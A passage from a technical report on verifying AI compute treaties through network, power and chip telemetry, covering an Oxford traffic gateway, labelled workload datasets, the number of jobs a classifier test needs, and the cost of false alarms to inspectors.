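Like the monitor in the two-node test, the on-chip counters depend on software that the prover controls, so the prover could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the chip protects its counters from tampering, a key built into the hardware signs the readings, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered the monitoring software. They describe the remaining problem as one of hardware security. According to them, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead looks for timing and memory signals that remain informative when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

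An outside meter can partly check the chip's own power readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with NVML's. Across 13 ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported, on top of a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the machine. The typical error was 38 watts, so the comparison could expose only large false readings.

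A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids the prover's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to require physical access, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. One probe per accelerator would mean 83,000 probes in Meta's data center. Network monitoring needs far fewer devices, since one switch serves many machines. The verifier would still have to own or secure those devices, because flow records from the prover's switches are no more trustworthy than counters from the prover's chips.

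Rahman has since moved toward outside sensors too, with a project on Manifund, a site where donors fund research proposals. The project description for *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* acknowledges that an operator could falsify NVML readings. The planned equipment includes a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a Rogowski coil around six RTX 3090 cards. The earlier transfer results suggest that a classifier trained only on these consumer cards might do poorly on data center chips.

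## Checking traffic against declared jobs

Kimpson got his best results by testing whether a chip was doing its declared work rather than identifying the type of work. A verifier can apply the same idea to network telemetry. The prover declares each job in advance, including which accelerators it uses and how it divides the model among them. The verifier then tests whether the traffic is consistent with the declaration.

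According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm that the prover ran the declared jobs, that those jobs follow the rules, that nothing else ran in the known data centers, and that no hidden data centers exist. Traffic records can help show that the declared jobs ran in the known data centers and that nothing else ran there.

### The Oxford gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway for checking declarations against a data center's external traffic. The gateway would sit on every link between the data center and the outside world. So far it exists only as a specification and a slow software simulation.

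The gateway relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash. A verifier who holds a hash can therefore check later whether the prover has produced the original data, without having seen it in the meantime. The procedure has four steps:

1. The gateway intercepts every packet, cleans the parts of its header that could carry hidden messages, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
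2. It hashes the contents of a set number of packets at a time and sends only the hashes to the verifier, with a timestamp. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy, so the prover can confirm that the verifier receives nothing else.
3. The verifier stores the hashes, and the prover stores the original data.
4. Later, the verifier picks a hash. The prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared job and checks the result against the hash without showing the verifier the data.

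Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token of an answer, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The prover keeps a table of which prompts each hash covers, so if that hash is challenged, the prover can look up the two prompts that the facility has to rerun.

The verifier can check a random sample of the records. If a fraction p of them is false, k random challenges will hit at least one false record with probability

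1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how much traffic the data center produces. This calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record.

The gateway records only traffic that enters or leaves the building, so a training run could exchange all its gradients inside without being recorded. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of such a run from leaving. If the prover used a secretly trained model to answer customers, for example, its answers would pass through the gateway, and the declared model would fail to reproduce them. But the draft treaty bans the run whether or not anyone uses the result. The gateway could help enforce that ban only indirectly, by confirming enough declared work to account for all the accelerators' time.

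### Where to observe

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* compares monitoring at the gateway with monitoring inside the data center. A unit of 256 accelerators serving a language model sends less than 1 gigabit per second of text to the outside, but its links to other units can carry about 200,000 gigabits per second. Cankaya estimates that monitoring the external links would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a data center, while monitoring the storage network would add 0.3 to 0.5 percent and monitoring the optical parts of the compute network 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

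A monitor on the storage network could hash all traffic. The records would show when a job loads a model, reads a dataset or saves a new copy of its weights. This would help check a declared inference service, which has to load a model but does not need to keep saving new versions of it.

The compute network carries too much data for that, so Cankaya proposes random samples. A splitter on every fiber would divert 5 or 10 percent of the light, and a switch would connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to the recording equipment. The prover could not predict which transfer the verifier would record. Each transfer would also carry a label with its job, layer and training step, so that the facility would know which small part of the job to rerun. Splitters don't work on copper cables, so this method can't record traffic inside a copper-wired rack unless the manufacturer helps.

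### Testing a prediction

An open classifier has to cope with any workload, including programs that nobody has recorded. A declaration gives the verifier a specific prediction to test. The 39-billion-parameter model discussed earlier is a convenient example, with 64 accelerators and batches of 1,536 sequences. If each accelerator sustains 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second, the declaration leads to these predictions:

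| Declared | Predicted traffic |
|---|---|
| 64 accelerators in eight nodes | One connected job with exactly that extent |
| 39 billion parameters | 7 GB of gradients per accelerator per step |
| 1,536 sequences per batch | 13 GB of pipeline traffic per accelerator per step |
| 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second | A gradient sum about every 77 seconds |

Gradient traffic grows with the size of the model, and pipeline traffic grows with the size of the batch. If both volumes match the declared job, the verifier no longer has to guess the chips' utilization. It can instead multiply the declared number of parameters by the number of tokens per step and by six to get the operations per step, here about 7.4 × 10^17. Ten days of such steps come to about 8.3 × 10^21 operations, just below the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

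Declarations also help in checking simulations. A climate model's grid and block size predict how much data its halo exchange moves and between which machines. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a simulation between two of its saved states to confirm that it is real.

A specific declaration also makes it easier to set the false-alarm rate, because the verifier needs only recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set his threshold so that 5 percent of windows in one set of declared work exceeded it. In a later test on recordings from another day, only 0.6 percent of answer-generation windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows exceeded the threshold.

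If the recordings leave out a permitted workload, as in Kimpson's test with prompt reading, the monitor raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake easy to notice. Other mistakes are harder to notice. When Kimpson included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold, but not in those that taught the model what to expect, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes of undeclared training and raised no alarms. Tampering with the recordings can have the same effect. A verifier can catch the idle-time mistake by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor flagged it in only 0.17 percent of windows. These results are for electric current on one chip, and neither the gateway design nor Cankaya's note includes a comparable test with network traffic.

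### A serving job with the wrong traffic

Suppose a prover declares that four racks of 72 accelerators are serving a 671-billion-parameter model, with a full copy in each rack. The verifier should find a megabyte or two per second of text entering and leaving each rack, and almost nothing passing between racks. Instead, the flow matrix shows all four racks starting to send at the same moment every 20 seconds, each passing about 2 terabytes to the next in a ring.

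The declaration is wrong or incomplete, and the verifier can see this without a classifier. The prover may have an innocent explanation, but that explanation will make predictions of its own:

- Loading a new version of the model would send 671 gigabytes to each rack at one byte per weight, in one direction, and normally only once.
- Processing requests in timed batches could produce regular bursts, but a rack handles only about 29 megabytes of text in 20 seconds.
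- Moving cached context from racks that read prompts to racks that write answers would produce one-way traffic. At 70 kilobytes per token, 2 terabytes would also require a rack to read 1.4 million tokens per second, about twice the generous speed assumed earlier.

A gradient sum fits much better. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. To sum them in a ring of four racks, each rack sends 1.5 times that amount, or 2 terabytes.

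This is strong evidence of undeclared training, but not yet of a run above the ceiling. Four current Nvidia racks would need roughly four to eight hours to reach the reporting threshold and between 16 days and a month to reach the banned level. The verifier would next check how long the bursts had continued and whether the racks had saved new weights to storage. If the monitor had sampled one of the bursts, the verifier could also ask the secure facility to examine the sample.

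The example is easy because the declaration predicted almost no traffic between racks. If the prover had declared one service spread over many eight-accelerator nodes, each node would legitimately send about 80 gigabytes per second to the others. By the earlier estimates, a gradient sum might add only 1 or 2 percent to that traffic, and a verifier would have to detect it by its regular timing. A vague declaration such as "inference on various models" causes a similar problem because it fits almost any traffic, so a treaty would have to list what each declaration must contain.

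### Storage, secrecy and reruns

Storing the external traffic is fairly cheap. For a data center with 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the prover would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. This is less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center, even with a very wasteful format of 200 bytes per token. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes to store a hash for every packet, but only about 1.3 petabytes if each hash covered 150 packets. Traffic inside the data center is harder to store, because a monitor on a single 100-gigabyte-per-second connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

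Hashes can also leak secrets if they cover too little text. A language model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could compute all 200,000 hashes in advance and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or having each hash cover about 100 packets.

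The hardest technical problem is that a rerun may not give the same result. Accelerators round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. Occasionally the difference changes a word, so the hash no longer matches. The facility can still check that the stored answer is the one that left the building, but it has to allow for small differences when it tests whether the declared model would have produced that answer. Cankaya and colleagues consider this allowance the design's largest remaining gap, because undeclared information could be hidden in the permitted differences. They point to software that DeepSeek released in 2026, which gives identical results however many requests are processed together, apparently with little loss of speed. The prover would also have to record the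 software version, random seeds and grouping of requests.

Rerunning an answer to check it takes seconds, but checking training takes much more computing time. Suppose a run on 1,024 accelerators has 30-second steps and saves its weights every 100 steps. Rerunning the work between two saved copies would occupy a trusted cluster of 64 similar accelerators for more than 13 hours. Reinforcement learning is even harder to check because the model generates its own training data during the run. One defense against faked training records is to fix a random order for the data in advance, but Baker and colleagues note that this doesn't work when the data doesn't exist yet.

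Declaring every job could be a burden for customers on a rental platform. Alibaba's service runs about 2,000 training jobs at a time. If they lasted an hour on average, customers would have to make 48,000 declarations a day. The scheduling software could fill in which accelerators each job uses and when, but only the customer knows the model's size and layout, and they may change both while debugging.

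Exempting small jobs would remove most declarations, but the exempt jobs could add up to a large amount of computation. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs with fewer than 17 nodes used 27 percent of the accelerator time. The same share of a cluster with 40,000 H100s would be 10,800 accelerators, which together could perform 10^24 operations in about a day. The verifier would still need flow records to confirm that the exempt jobs stayed separate, and storage records to see whether they passed models to one another.

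### Metadata or content

Scher and Thiergart argue on practical grounds for using only metadata, meaning the amounts, times and endpoints of transfers. They expect that a bandwidth limit would require physical access to the data center but only minor changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors would not have to see any code. Rerunning declared work, by contrast, requires a data center that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order" between rival governments.

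Baker and colleagues argue that classifying workloads from high-level measurements is too coarse to complete any of the verifier's four tasks. For example, the draft treaty's technical body may exempt medical AI from the ceiling, but a medical model and a chatbot with the same dimensions produce the same gradient traffic. The verifier would need the training data or the finished model to tell which one the prover was training. But a complete content check requires analyzing tapped data, which is still an unsolved problem.

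The choice between metadata and content depends partly on the rule. A limit on computing applies to the kind and size of a job, so metadata and a detailed declaration could settle many cases. Exemptions and disputes require content. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for both, since it lists declarations, reruns and bandwidth limits. A verifier could compare all declared jobs with their traffic, then send only the mismatches and a random sample of the rest for a rerun. The random sample could catch false declarations that still match the traffic.

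Power meters or other sensors could then help account for the time that declared jobs leave unexplained. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

and compares the result with the chip-hours actually used. Take 1,024 H100s that were busy for 30 days, or about 737,000 chip-hours, with 10^24 declared operations. At an assumed utilization of 50 percent, the declaration explains only 562,000 of them. The rest would be enough for another 3 × 10^23 operations. But if the real utilization was 38 percent, the declared job used all the time and the prover has nothing to hide. The pattern of traffic or power over time could help decide between these explanations.

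Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent layers of evidence, including network taps, power sensors, chip security features, and whistleblowers. If one layer detects 70 percent of violations and another 60 percent, together they miss 12 percent, provided their failures are unrelated. Flow records and declarations would not be fully independent if both relied on the prover's inventory of machines. Extra layers help only with the tasks they cover, and a prover who expects to be caught in a monitored data center may use a hidden one.

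These methods are best suited to detecting large violations. Baker and colleagues designed their framework for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and they expect off-chip monitoring to leave a significant margin of error. The draft treaty's ceiling is much lower. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, a banned run could go undetected if 1 percent of the capacity were left unexplained for two weeks.

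## Labelled data and the size of test an error rate needs

An error rate can only be measured on jobs whose true workload is known, whether the verifier checks traffic against a declaration or classifies it directly. This knowledge, called ground truth, is scarce for network telemetry. Cloud companies record traffic from thousands of accelerators but often can't see what their customers run. Researchers can label their own jobs correctly, but they seldom have that many accelerators.

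### The MIT Supercloud dataset

Governance papers most readily cite a public dataset from a supercomputer at MIT. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues released it in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021). It contains monitoring logs from 224 nodes with two Nvidia V100 accelerators each, and from nodes with only ordinary processors. Their software recorded each accelerator's utilization, memory use, temperature and power draw ten times a second, and each job's processor and file activity every ten seconds. The collection has since grown to more than two million traces, according to *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025).

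The published fields include no flow records, switch counters or network-card counters. The closest substitutes describe storage: how much each job read and wrote, how many requests each node sent to the shared file system, and how long the file system took to respond. The only field about a data link gives the width of the accelerator's PCIe connection, which was the same for every job. The dataset therefore can't test a network classifier. Switch records from this machine would also have been of limited use, because 85 percent of the accelerator jobs ran on a single chip. Each node's two accelerators shared a 25-gigabit link, about a sixty-fourth of the back-end capacity per accelerator in Meta's data center.

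Most of the traces have no labels either. Samsi and colleagues removed the job names, which might have hinted at what each job was, to protect users' privacy. The labels come from a much smaller set of jobs, all of them training runs, that the researchers ran themselves. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 of these jobs, covering ten neural-network architectures in 26 variants. The set is uneven, with 1,431 jobs for U-Net, which marks out regions of an image, and 27 for PNA, which analyzes networks of linked items.

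The challenge was to name the variant from about a minute of readings by seven accelerator sensors. These readings form a table M with 540 rows and seven columns. The product MᵀM is a seven-by-seven table of how strongly each pair of sensors varies together, and it has only 28 distinct entries because it is symmetric. A random forest given these 28 numbers named the right variant 93.0 percent of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. No method did better than 83.2 percent on the job's first minute, possibly because many programs load and prepare their data in similar ways.

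Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the best result to just over 95 percent. They divided each complete recording into 100 or 1,000 windows and used the average or spread of each sensor's readings within each window. They report a five-point improvement over simpler methods that they tested themselves, but the gain over the 93.0 percent from Tang and colleagues is about two points. Because the method uses the whole recording, a monitor would have to wait until a job had finished.

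The 95 percent may be too high for a new job. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 accelerator recordings, nearly six per job, because many jobs used several accelerators. Weiss and colleagues divided the recordings at random, with four-fifths for training the classifier and one-fifth for testing it. They kept the proportions of the labels equal but don't mention keeping each job's recordings together. In a job with six recordings, the chance that a test recording has at least one sibling in the training data is

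1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97 percent.

Samples from the same training run look nearly alike, so the score could be inflated for the same reason as the scores from the Berkeley and Mira logs.

Heim and colleagues cite the 95 percent figure as accuracy across ten architectures and warn that it may not carry over to a commercial data center. Researchers who run their own jobs tend to use standard software and data, and they cover few hardware configurations and sizes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites the challenge as evidence that a classifier can separate machine learning from other computing. Like LLMPrism's evaluation, the labeled set contains only training runs, so it can't support that claim or give a false-alarm rate.

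In 2021, Samsi and colleagues listed the more relevant question of whether AI jobs could be distinguished from other computing. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific programs to the labeled set. The 2025 account of the project reports that dozens of MIT undergraduates have worked on workload classification and other problems in short courses, but it gives no new accuracy figure. The code for the labeled jobs is public, so a group with a similar cluster could rerun them and record the switch counters. That would be an easy way to start a labeled network dataset, though the models are small and old by current standards.

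### Replayed traffic and production traces

Researchers without a large cluster can generate training traffic artificially. Vogt, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing LLM Training Workloads*, present GPTraffic, which uses a programmable switch to send bursts shaped like those that Alibaba has reported from its own network. The prototype produces three kinds:

| Rate during a burst | Length | Repeats every | Data per burst |
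|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 25 GB |
| 50 gigabits per second | 1 second | 5 seconds | 6.25 GB |
| 20 gigabits per second | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.25 GB |

This is a good way to test a measuring instrument. The verifier knows what the switch sent, so a monitor that reports 20 gigabytes for a 25-gigabyte burst is losing data. A frequency analysis should find periods of nine, five and two seconds. The two-second case is especially useful because it is at the limit of what a monitor taking one reading per second can measure.

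The prototype has been demonstrated with only 30 seconds of traffic, and several parts are unfinished, including one that would turn a description of a job into a traffic schedule and another that would add faults such as lost or delayed packets. Even a finished version would test a classifier only against the replay designers' idea of what training traffic looks like. If they and the classifier's designers both expect one large burst per step, the classifier will score well whether or not real jobs behave that way.

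*AICB*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, describes an Alibaba Cloud benchmark that imitates training traffic more closely by starting from the training software. For a chosen model, it lists every exchange in order, with its type, size and participants, and then carries out those exchanges on a real network. One version modifies Nvidia's communication library to produce the same traffic from ordinary servers without accelerators. The benchmark can also measure how long each calculation takes on a real accelerator and leave matching gaps between exchanges.

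The developers compared it with real training of a 7-billion-parameter model on two nodes. Tensor groups of eight fill a node of eight accelerators, so only the data-parallel traffic would have reached a switch between the nodes. Here the imitation was close:

| Data-parallel exchange | Real training | AICB |
|---|---|---|
| Summing gradients | 3.13 GB | 3.09 GB |
| Collecting updated weights | 1.57 GB | 1.55 GB |

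Both figures are about 1 percent too low. AICB produced tensor-parallel exchanges of the right size, but 8 to 10 percent too few of the main kinds. The published comparison covers sizes and counts but not timing, so it gives more support for testing volume rules with AICB than for testing rhythm-based methods. With only two nodes, the comparison also omits pipeline traffic and congestion from neighboring jobs.

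AICB also covers only training. StressBench, which recreates the traffic of small scientific programs, could supply some of the traffic from permitted workloads. A tester would still need realistic inference traffic, including the expert exchanges and cache transfers that most resemble training.

Production traces contain real customers, real congestion and a realistic mix of jobs, but usually not the true identity of each job. Most also lack useful network data. In their survey of public datasets, Samsi and colleagues note that Google's traces contain only summaries of processor use, and that the Atlas collection, from a national laboratory and a hedge fund, has no processor or accelerator readings over time. Microsoft's Philly traces include network use for 117,325 jobs, but all of those jobs were neural-network training, and network use was recorded only once a minute, which would hide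 most training steps. Records from Blue Waters, a scientific supercomputer in Illinois, cover 10.5 million jobs and include the status of communication links. Few of those jobs would be large AI training runs, so nearly every alarm from a training detector would be false.

More detailed records exist but are not public. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), for example, analyzes records from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Berkeley Lab's computing center, and states that only authorized users can obtain them.

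A tester with access to such records wouldn't have to label everything. If a classifier flags 50 of 10,000 production jobs, at most 50 are false alarms, and the tester can find the exact number by asking 50 users what they were running. Finding missed training runs takes more work, because they could be anywhere among the other 9,950 jobs. The tester would have to investigate a random sample of those, and if training is rare, the sample may contain no training runs.

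### How many jobs a test needs

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate p and faces n independent jobs. The chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

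| Independent jobs, no errors | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The second row applies to LLMPrism, which found 19 training jobs on Huawei Cloud. Even if it drew the boundary of every job correctly, the method could still fail on one job in seven. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 permitted jobs with no false alarms.

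If the classifier makes one mistake, the test needs about 47,000 jobs, and if it makes three, the test needs about 78,000. A tester should therefore plan for some mistakes. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,000, half what the standard allows, would complete 30,000 jobs without an error only 22 percent of the time. It would pass about three times in four on a test that sets the same standard with 170,000 jobs and up to ten false alarms. The parties have to fix the number of jobs and the allowed errors in advance, because a tester who keeps adding jobs until the result looks good can make a poor classifier pass.

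All these figures assume independent jobs, which is the hardest condition to meet. A job recorded for a day yields 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, but it is still one job. Repeated runs of one program add something, but much less than runs of different programs. A standard approximation for the effective number of jobs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of runs per program and r is the correlation between errors on runs of the same program. If r is zero, every run counts in full. If r is one, the classifier is either always right or always wrong about a program, and only the number of programs counts.

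A test of 300 programs with 100 runs each has 30,000 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same program is just 0.1, the runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent jobs, and a test with no errors would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent. If the correlation is one, they are equivalent to 300 jobs and the limit is 1 percent. Kimpson's retrained classifier flagged every window of prompt reading, which shows that correlations near one are realistic. The 537 permitted runs in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* came from fewer than 60 workloads, so even a perfect score would not have ruled out failure on about 5 percent of programs.

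Finding enough different programs is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Running 30,000 permitted jobs on 64 accelerators each for ten minutes would take 320,000 accelerator-hours. Adding 300 training runs, enough to show a miss rate below 1 percent, would take about 307,000 more if each used 1,024 H100s for an hour. Meta's 83,000-accelerator data center could do all of this in under eight hours, and each training run would stay below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. But it may be impossible to find 30,000 different permitted programs that run across many accelerators, since the largest of the Berkeley studies had only 29 programs.

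A tester could instead report two rates. The first is the share of programs that the classifier persistently gets wrong, which a test on a few hundred varied programs can bound at around 1 percent. The second is how often the classifier errs on programs it normally recognizes, which many repeated runs can measure much more precisely. When a new program triggers constant alarms, the verifier could record the program's traffic under supervision and add it to the declared baseline.

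### A test that both sides could accept

No published study of network classification comes close to these numbers, so a treaty would need its own test. The test should concentrate on workloads that are hard to tell apart. The permitted workloads should include reading prompts, generating text across many nodes, generating images or video, grid simulation, particle simulation, and loosely connected work such as Monte Carlo programs. The training workloads should include dense and mixture-of-experts models, fine-tuning that updates few weights, and reinforcement learning. The tester should run disguised training in a separate round and report its detection rate separately, because a combined rate would depend mostly on how many ordinary and disguised runs the test included.

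The upper limit on the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of jobs. Suppose each of the six permitted kinds contributes 5,000 independent jobs and the test produces no false alarms. The limit is then 0.06 percent for any single kind and 0.01 percent for an equal mixture. If nine-tenths of a real data center's permitted jobs are of one kind, its limit rises to about 0.05 percent, because any errors the test missed could all be in that kind. The tester should therefore publish results for each kind, so that a verifier can apply them to the mix at a particular site.

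Jobs should range from two nodes to several hundred. Many should run at once on shared switches, because the test should show whether a monitor can separate one job from another, and because competing traffic changes the timing that some methods depend on. Lucid Computing's planned test on two servers can check a traffic limiter, but it is too small to test whether a method finds the extent of a large job. A few jobs should run for weeks and move between nodes partway through, because the one-hour runs can't show whether a monitor recognizes a job after it moves.

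Blind labeling would keep the monitoring team from tuning its thresholds to the answers. A neutral coordinator would draw the jobs at random and publish a hash of the job list, so that nobody could alter it later unnoticed. The team would then freeze its software. The coordinator would start the jobs, give the team only the telemetry, and reveal the list after the team had submitted its answers. The labels should come from the coordinator's records of what it started, because names taken from files or job scripts are often wrong, as on the Cori supercomputer. The parties would also have to agree beforehand on how to label programs like DeePMD that mix AI and simulation.

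Both governments would need to help choose the jobs. False alarms harm the prover, so it has good reason to submit the permitted programs most likely to cause them. It could also submit unusual programs to make the verifier loosen its thresholds. The verifier has similar reasons to choose the training runs it most fears missing. If each side chose half of the jobs, the coordinator could reveal any large difference between the halves by reporting their results separately. The prover could include secret programs without showing their code to the monitoring team, but someone both sides trust would have to confirm the labels. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies with similar hardware pool their labeled data, which would add variety that no single company has.

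The results would also go out of date. A new chip can change the length of a training step, a larger NVLink domain can take traffic off the back-end network, and a software update can change how the same model is divided. After a hardware change, the coordinator could rerun a reserved set of known programs, and any new errors would suggest that the hardware caused them. After a software change, the test would also need new programs. A retest with 300 varied jobs would quickly reveal a serious failure, but finding no errors would show only that the error rate is below 1 percent. Showing again that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take another 30,000 jobs. The verifier would probably have to collect most of these during normal operation, by investigating every alarm and a random sample of the jobs that raised none.

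## What false alarms cost under a treaty

A verifier who investigates every alarm gradually learns how often the classifier is wrong, but each investigation takes staff time and intrudes on the prover. The number of investigations depends on the false-alarm rate and on how rare violations are.

### One facility for a month

Take a hypothetical data center that runs 10,000 permitted jobs and one banned training run each month. Suppose a classifier there detects 98.9 percent of violations and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of permitted jobs. These are the rates that *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports for counters on the chip. In an average month the verifier gets

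10,000 × 0.0306 = 306

false alarms and 0.989 true ones. The chance that a given alarm is right is 0.989 out of 306.989, or about 0.3 percent.

In the original test, where more than half of the windows came from training, 97.4 percent of alarms were right. The classifier's alarms therefore look excellent in that test but nearly useless under a treaty. The classifier is still good at clearing jobs, since an unflagged job has only about a one in 880,000 chance of being a violation.

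The table shows how far the false-alarm rate would have to fall, with the detection rate unchanged.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 306 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

One violation a month would be a lot for a single facility under a working treaty. If the facility committed one violation every ten years, even the classifier in the last row would raise 120 false alarms for each real one.

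The published rates describe 30-second windows, so applying them to whole jobs is only an illustration. An hour-long job contains 120 windows. If errors in different windows were independent, and one flagged window were enough for an alarm, about 98 percent of permitted hour-long jobs would trigger false alarms. A real monitor would have to combine results across windows before alerting anyone.

The classifier would also flag nearly all small, permitted training runs, so the verifier should first use accelerator-days to rule out small jobs. If this removed 95 percent of the permitted jobs, the classifier would wrongly flag about 15 of the remaining 500, and 6 percent of its alarms would be correct. The calculations below include all 10,000 jobs, which is the harder case.

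### Evidence over many windows

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points to a violation. It is the probability of the evidence if the job is a violation, divided by its probability if the job is permitted. For one flagged window it is 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds start at 1 to 10,000. If errors are independent, the ratios for successive windows multiply, and four flagged windows in a row are almost conclusive. The last column of the table is instead for a classifier that always flags 1 percent of permitted jobs and makes random errors on the rest, with the same overall false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent per window.

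| Flagged windows in a row | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Chance of a violation, independent errors | Chance of a violation, 1% of permitted jobs always flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1,045 | 9% | about 1% |
| 3 | 34,000 | 77% | about 1% |
| 4 | 1.1 million | 99% | about 1% |

In the last column, adding windows soon stops helping because it removes only the random errors. The classifier always mistakes the same 100 permitted jobs for violations, however long the verifier watches. If a share s of permitted jobs is always misclassified, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 1/s, which is 100 here. For half the alarms in this facility to be correct, s would have to be about one in 10,000 or less.

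The published results suggest that recurring errors are common. Accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for every window length from 15 seconds to two minutes. If errors in successive 15-second pieces were independent, a majority vote among eight of them would be wrong less than once in 100,000 recordings. The classifier didn't take such a vote, so the comparison is rough, but errors tied to particular runs or programs would explain why longer windows didn't help. In a direct example of a recurring error, Kimpson's classifier flagged every window of prompt reading.

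### Where to set the threshold

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* notes that its classifier produces a probability of training, so the user can choose the threshold for an alarm. A regulator might choose a low threshold to catch every run, while a cloud company would prefer a high one to avoid bothering customers. Either would first need to convert the probability to a likelihood ratio, because the classifier learned from data weighted equally between training and other work. A score of 99 percent corresponds to a ratio of about 99, which in the hypothetical facility means only about a 1 percent chance of a violation.

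The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed violation, and q the chance that a job is a violation, given the evidence. Ignoring the job costs q × M on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − q) × F. An alarm is worthwhile when the first cost is larger, or when

q / (1 − q) > F / M.

The left side is the odds after the evidence, which equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the number of violating jobs per permitted job. The rule is therefore to raise an alarm when

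likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (permitted jobs / violating jobs).

The table shows this rule applied to two responses, on the assumption that a missed violation does as much harm as 1,000 unnecessary queries to the prover, and an unnecessary inspection does as much harm as 50.

| | Query | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 50 |
| Cost of a miss | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 10 | 500 |
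| Equivalent chance of a violation | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Flagged windows needed if errors are independent | 1 | 2 |
| Flagged windows needed if 1% of permitted jobs are always flagged | 1 | No number is enough |

A single flagged window justifies a query, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. The 306 queries cost 306 units a month and prevent an average of 989 units of harm, assuming a query exposes the violation. As the last row shows, if 1 percent of permitted jobs always look like training, this classifier can never justify an inspection by itself, and the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. For the classifier to justify an inspection, recurring errors would have to affect fewer than one permitted job in 500. Showing that would require testing it on about 1,500 different programs and finding no recurring errors.

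The two sides are unlikely to agree on the inputs. A government that fears a secret superintelligence project will set M very high, while one with valuable secrets in its data centers will set F high. The number of violations is also a guess, and monitoring may change it. If a good classifier deters violations, a larger share of its alarms will be false, and its users may conclude that it doesn't work.

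The parties could avoid these disputes by starting from the inspectors' capacity. If inspectors can handle ten alarms a month from 10,000 jobs, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than 0.1 percent, and the verifier accepts whatever detection rate that limit allows. This is easier to negotiate, but it ignores the harm a missed violation could do.

### What each side pays

The verifier's inspectors must spend time on every false alarm. If each takes eight hours to resolve, 306 false alarms take about 2,450 hours a month, the work of 15 full-time inspectors at one facility. With too few inspectors, a sensitive classifier can catch fewer violations than a stricter one. Suppose the staff can examine only 100 alarms a month, chosen at random from 307. The effective detection rate falls from 98.9 to 32 percent. A stricter threshold that flagged 80 percent of violations and 0.3 percent of permitted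 jobs would raise about 31 alarms. The staff could examine them all, so the effective detection rate would stay at 80 percent. Inspectors who have seen hundreds of false alarms may also examine the next one carelessly, which would lower the detection rate further.

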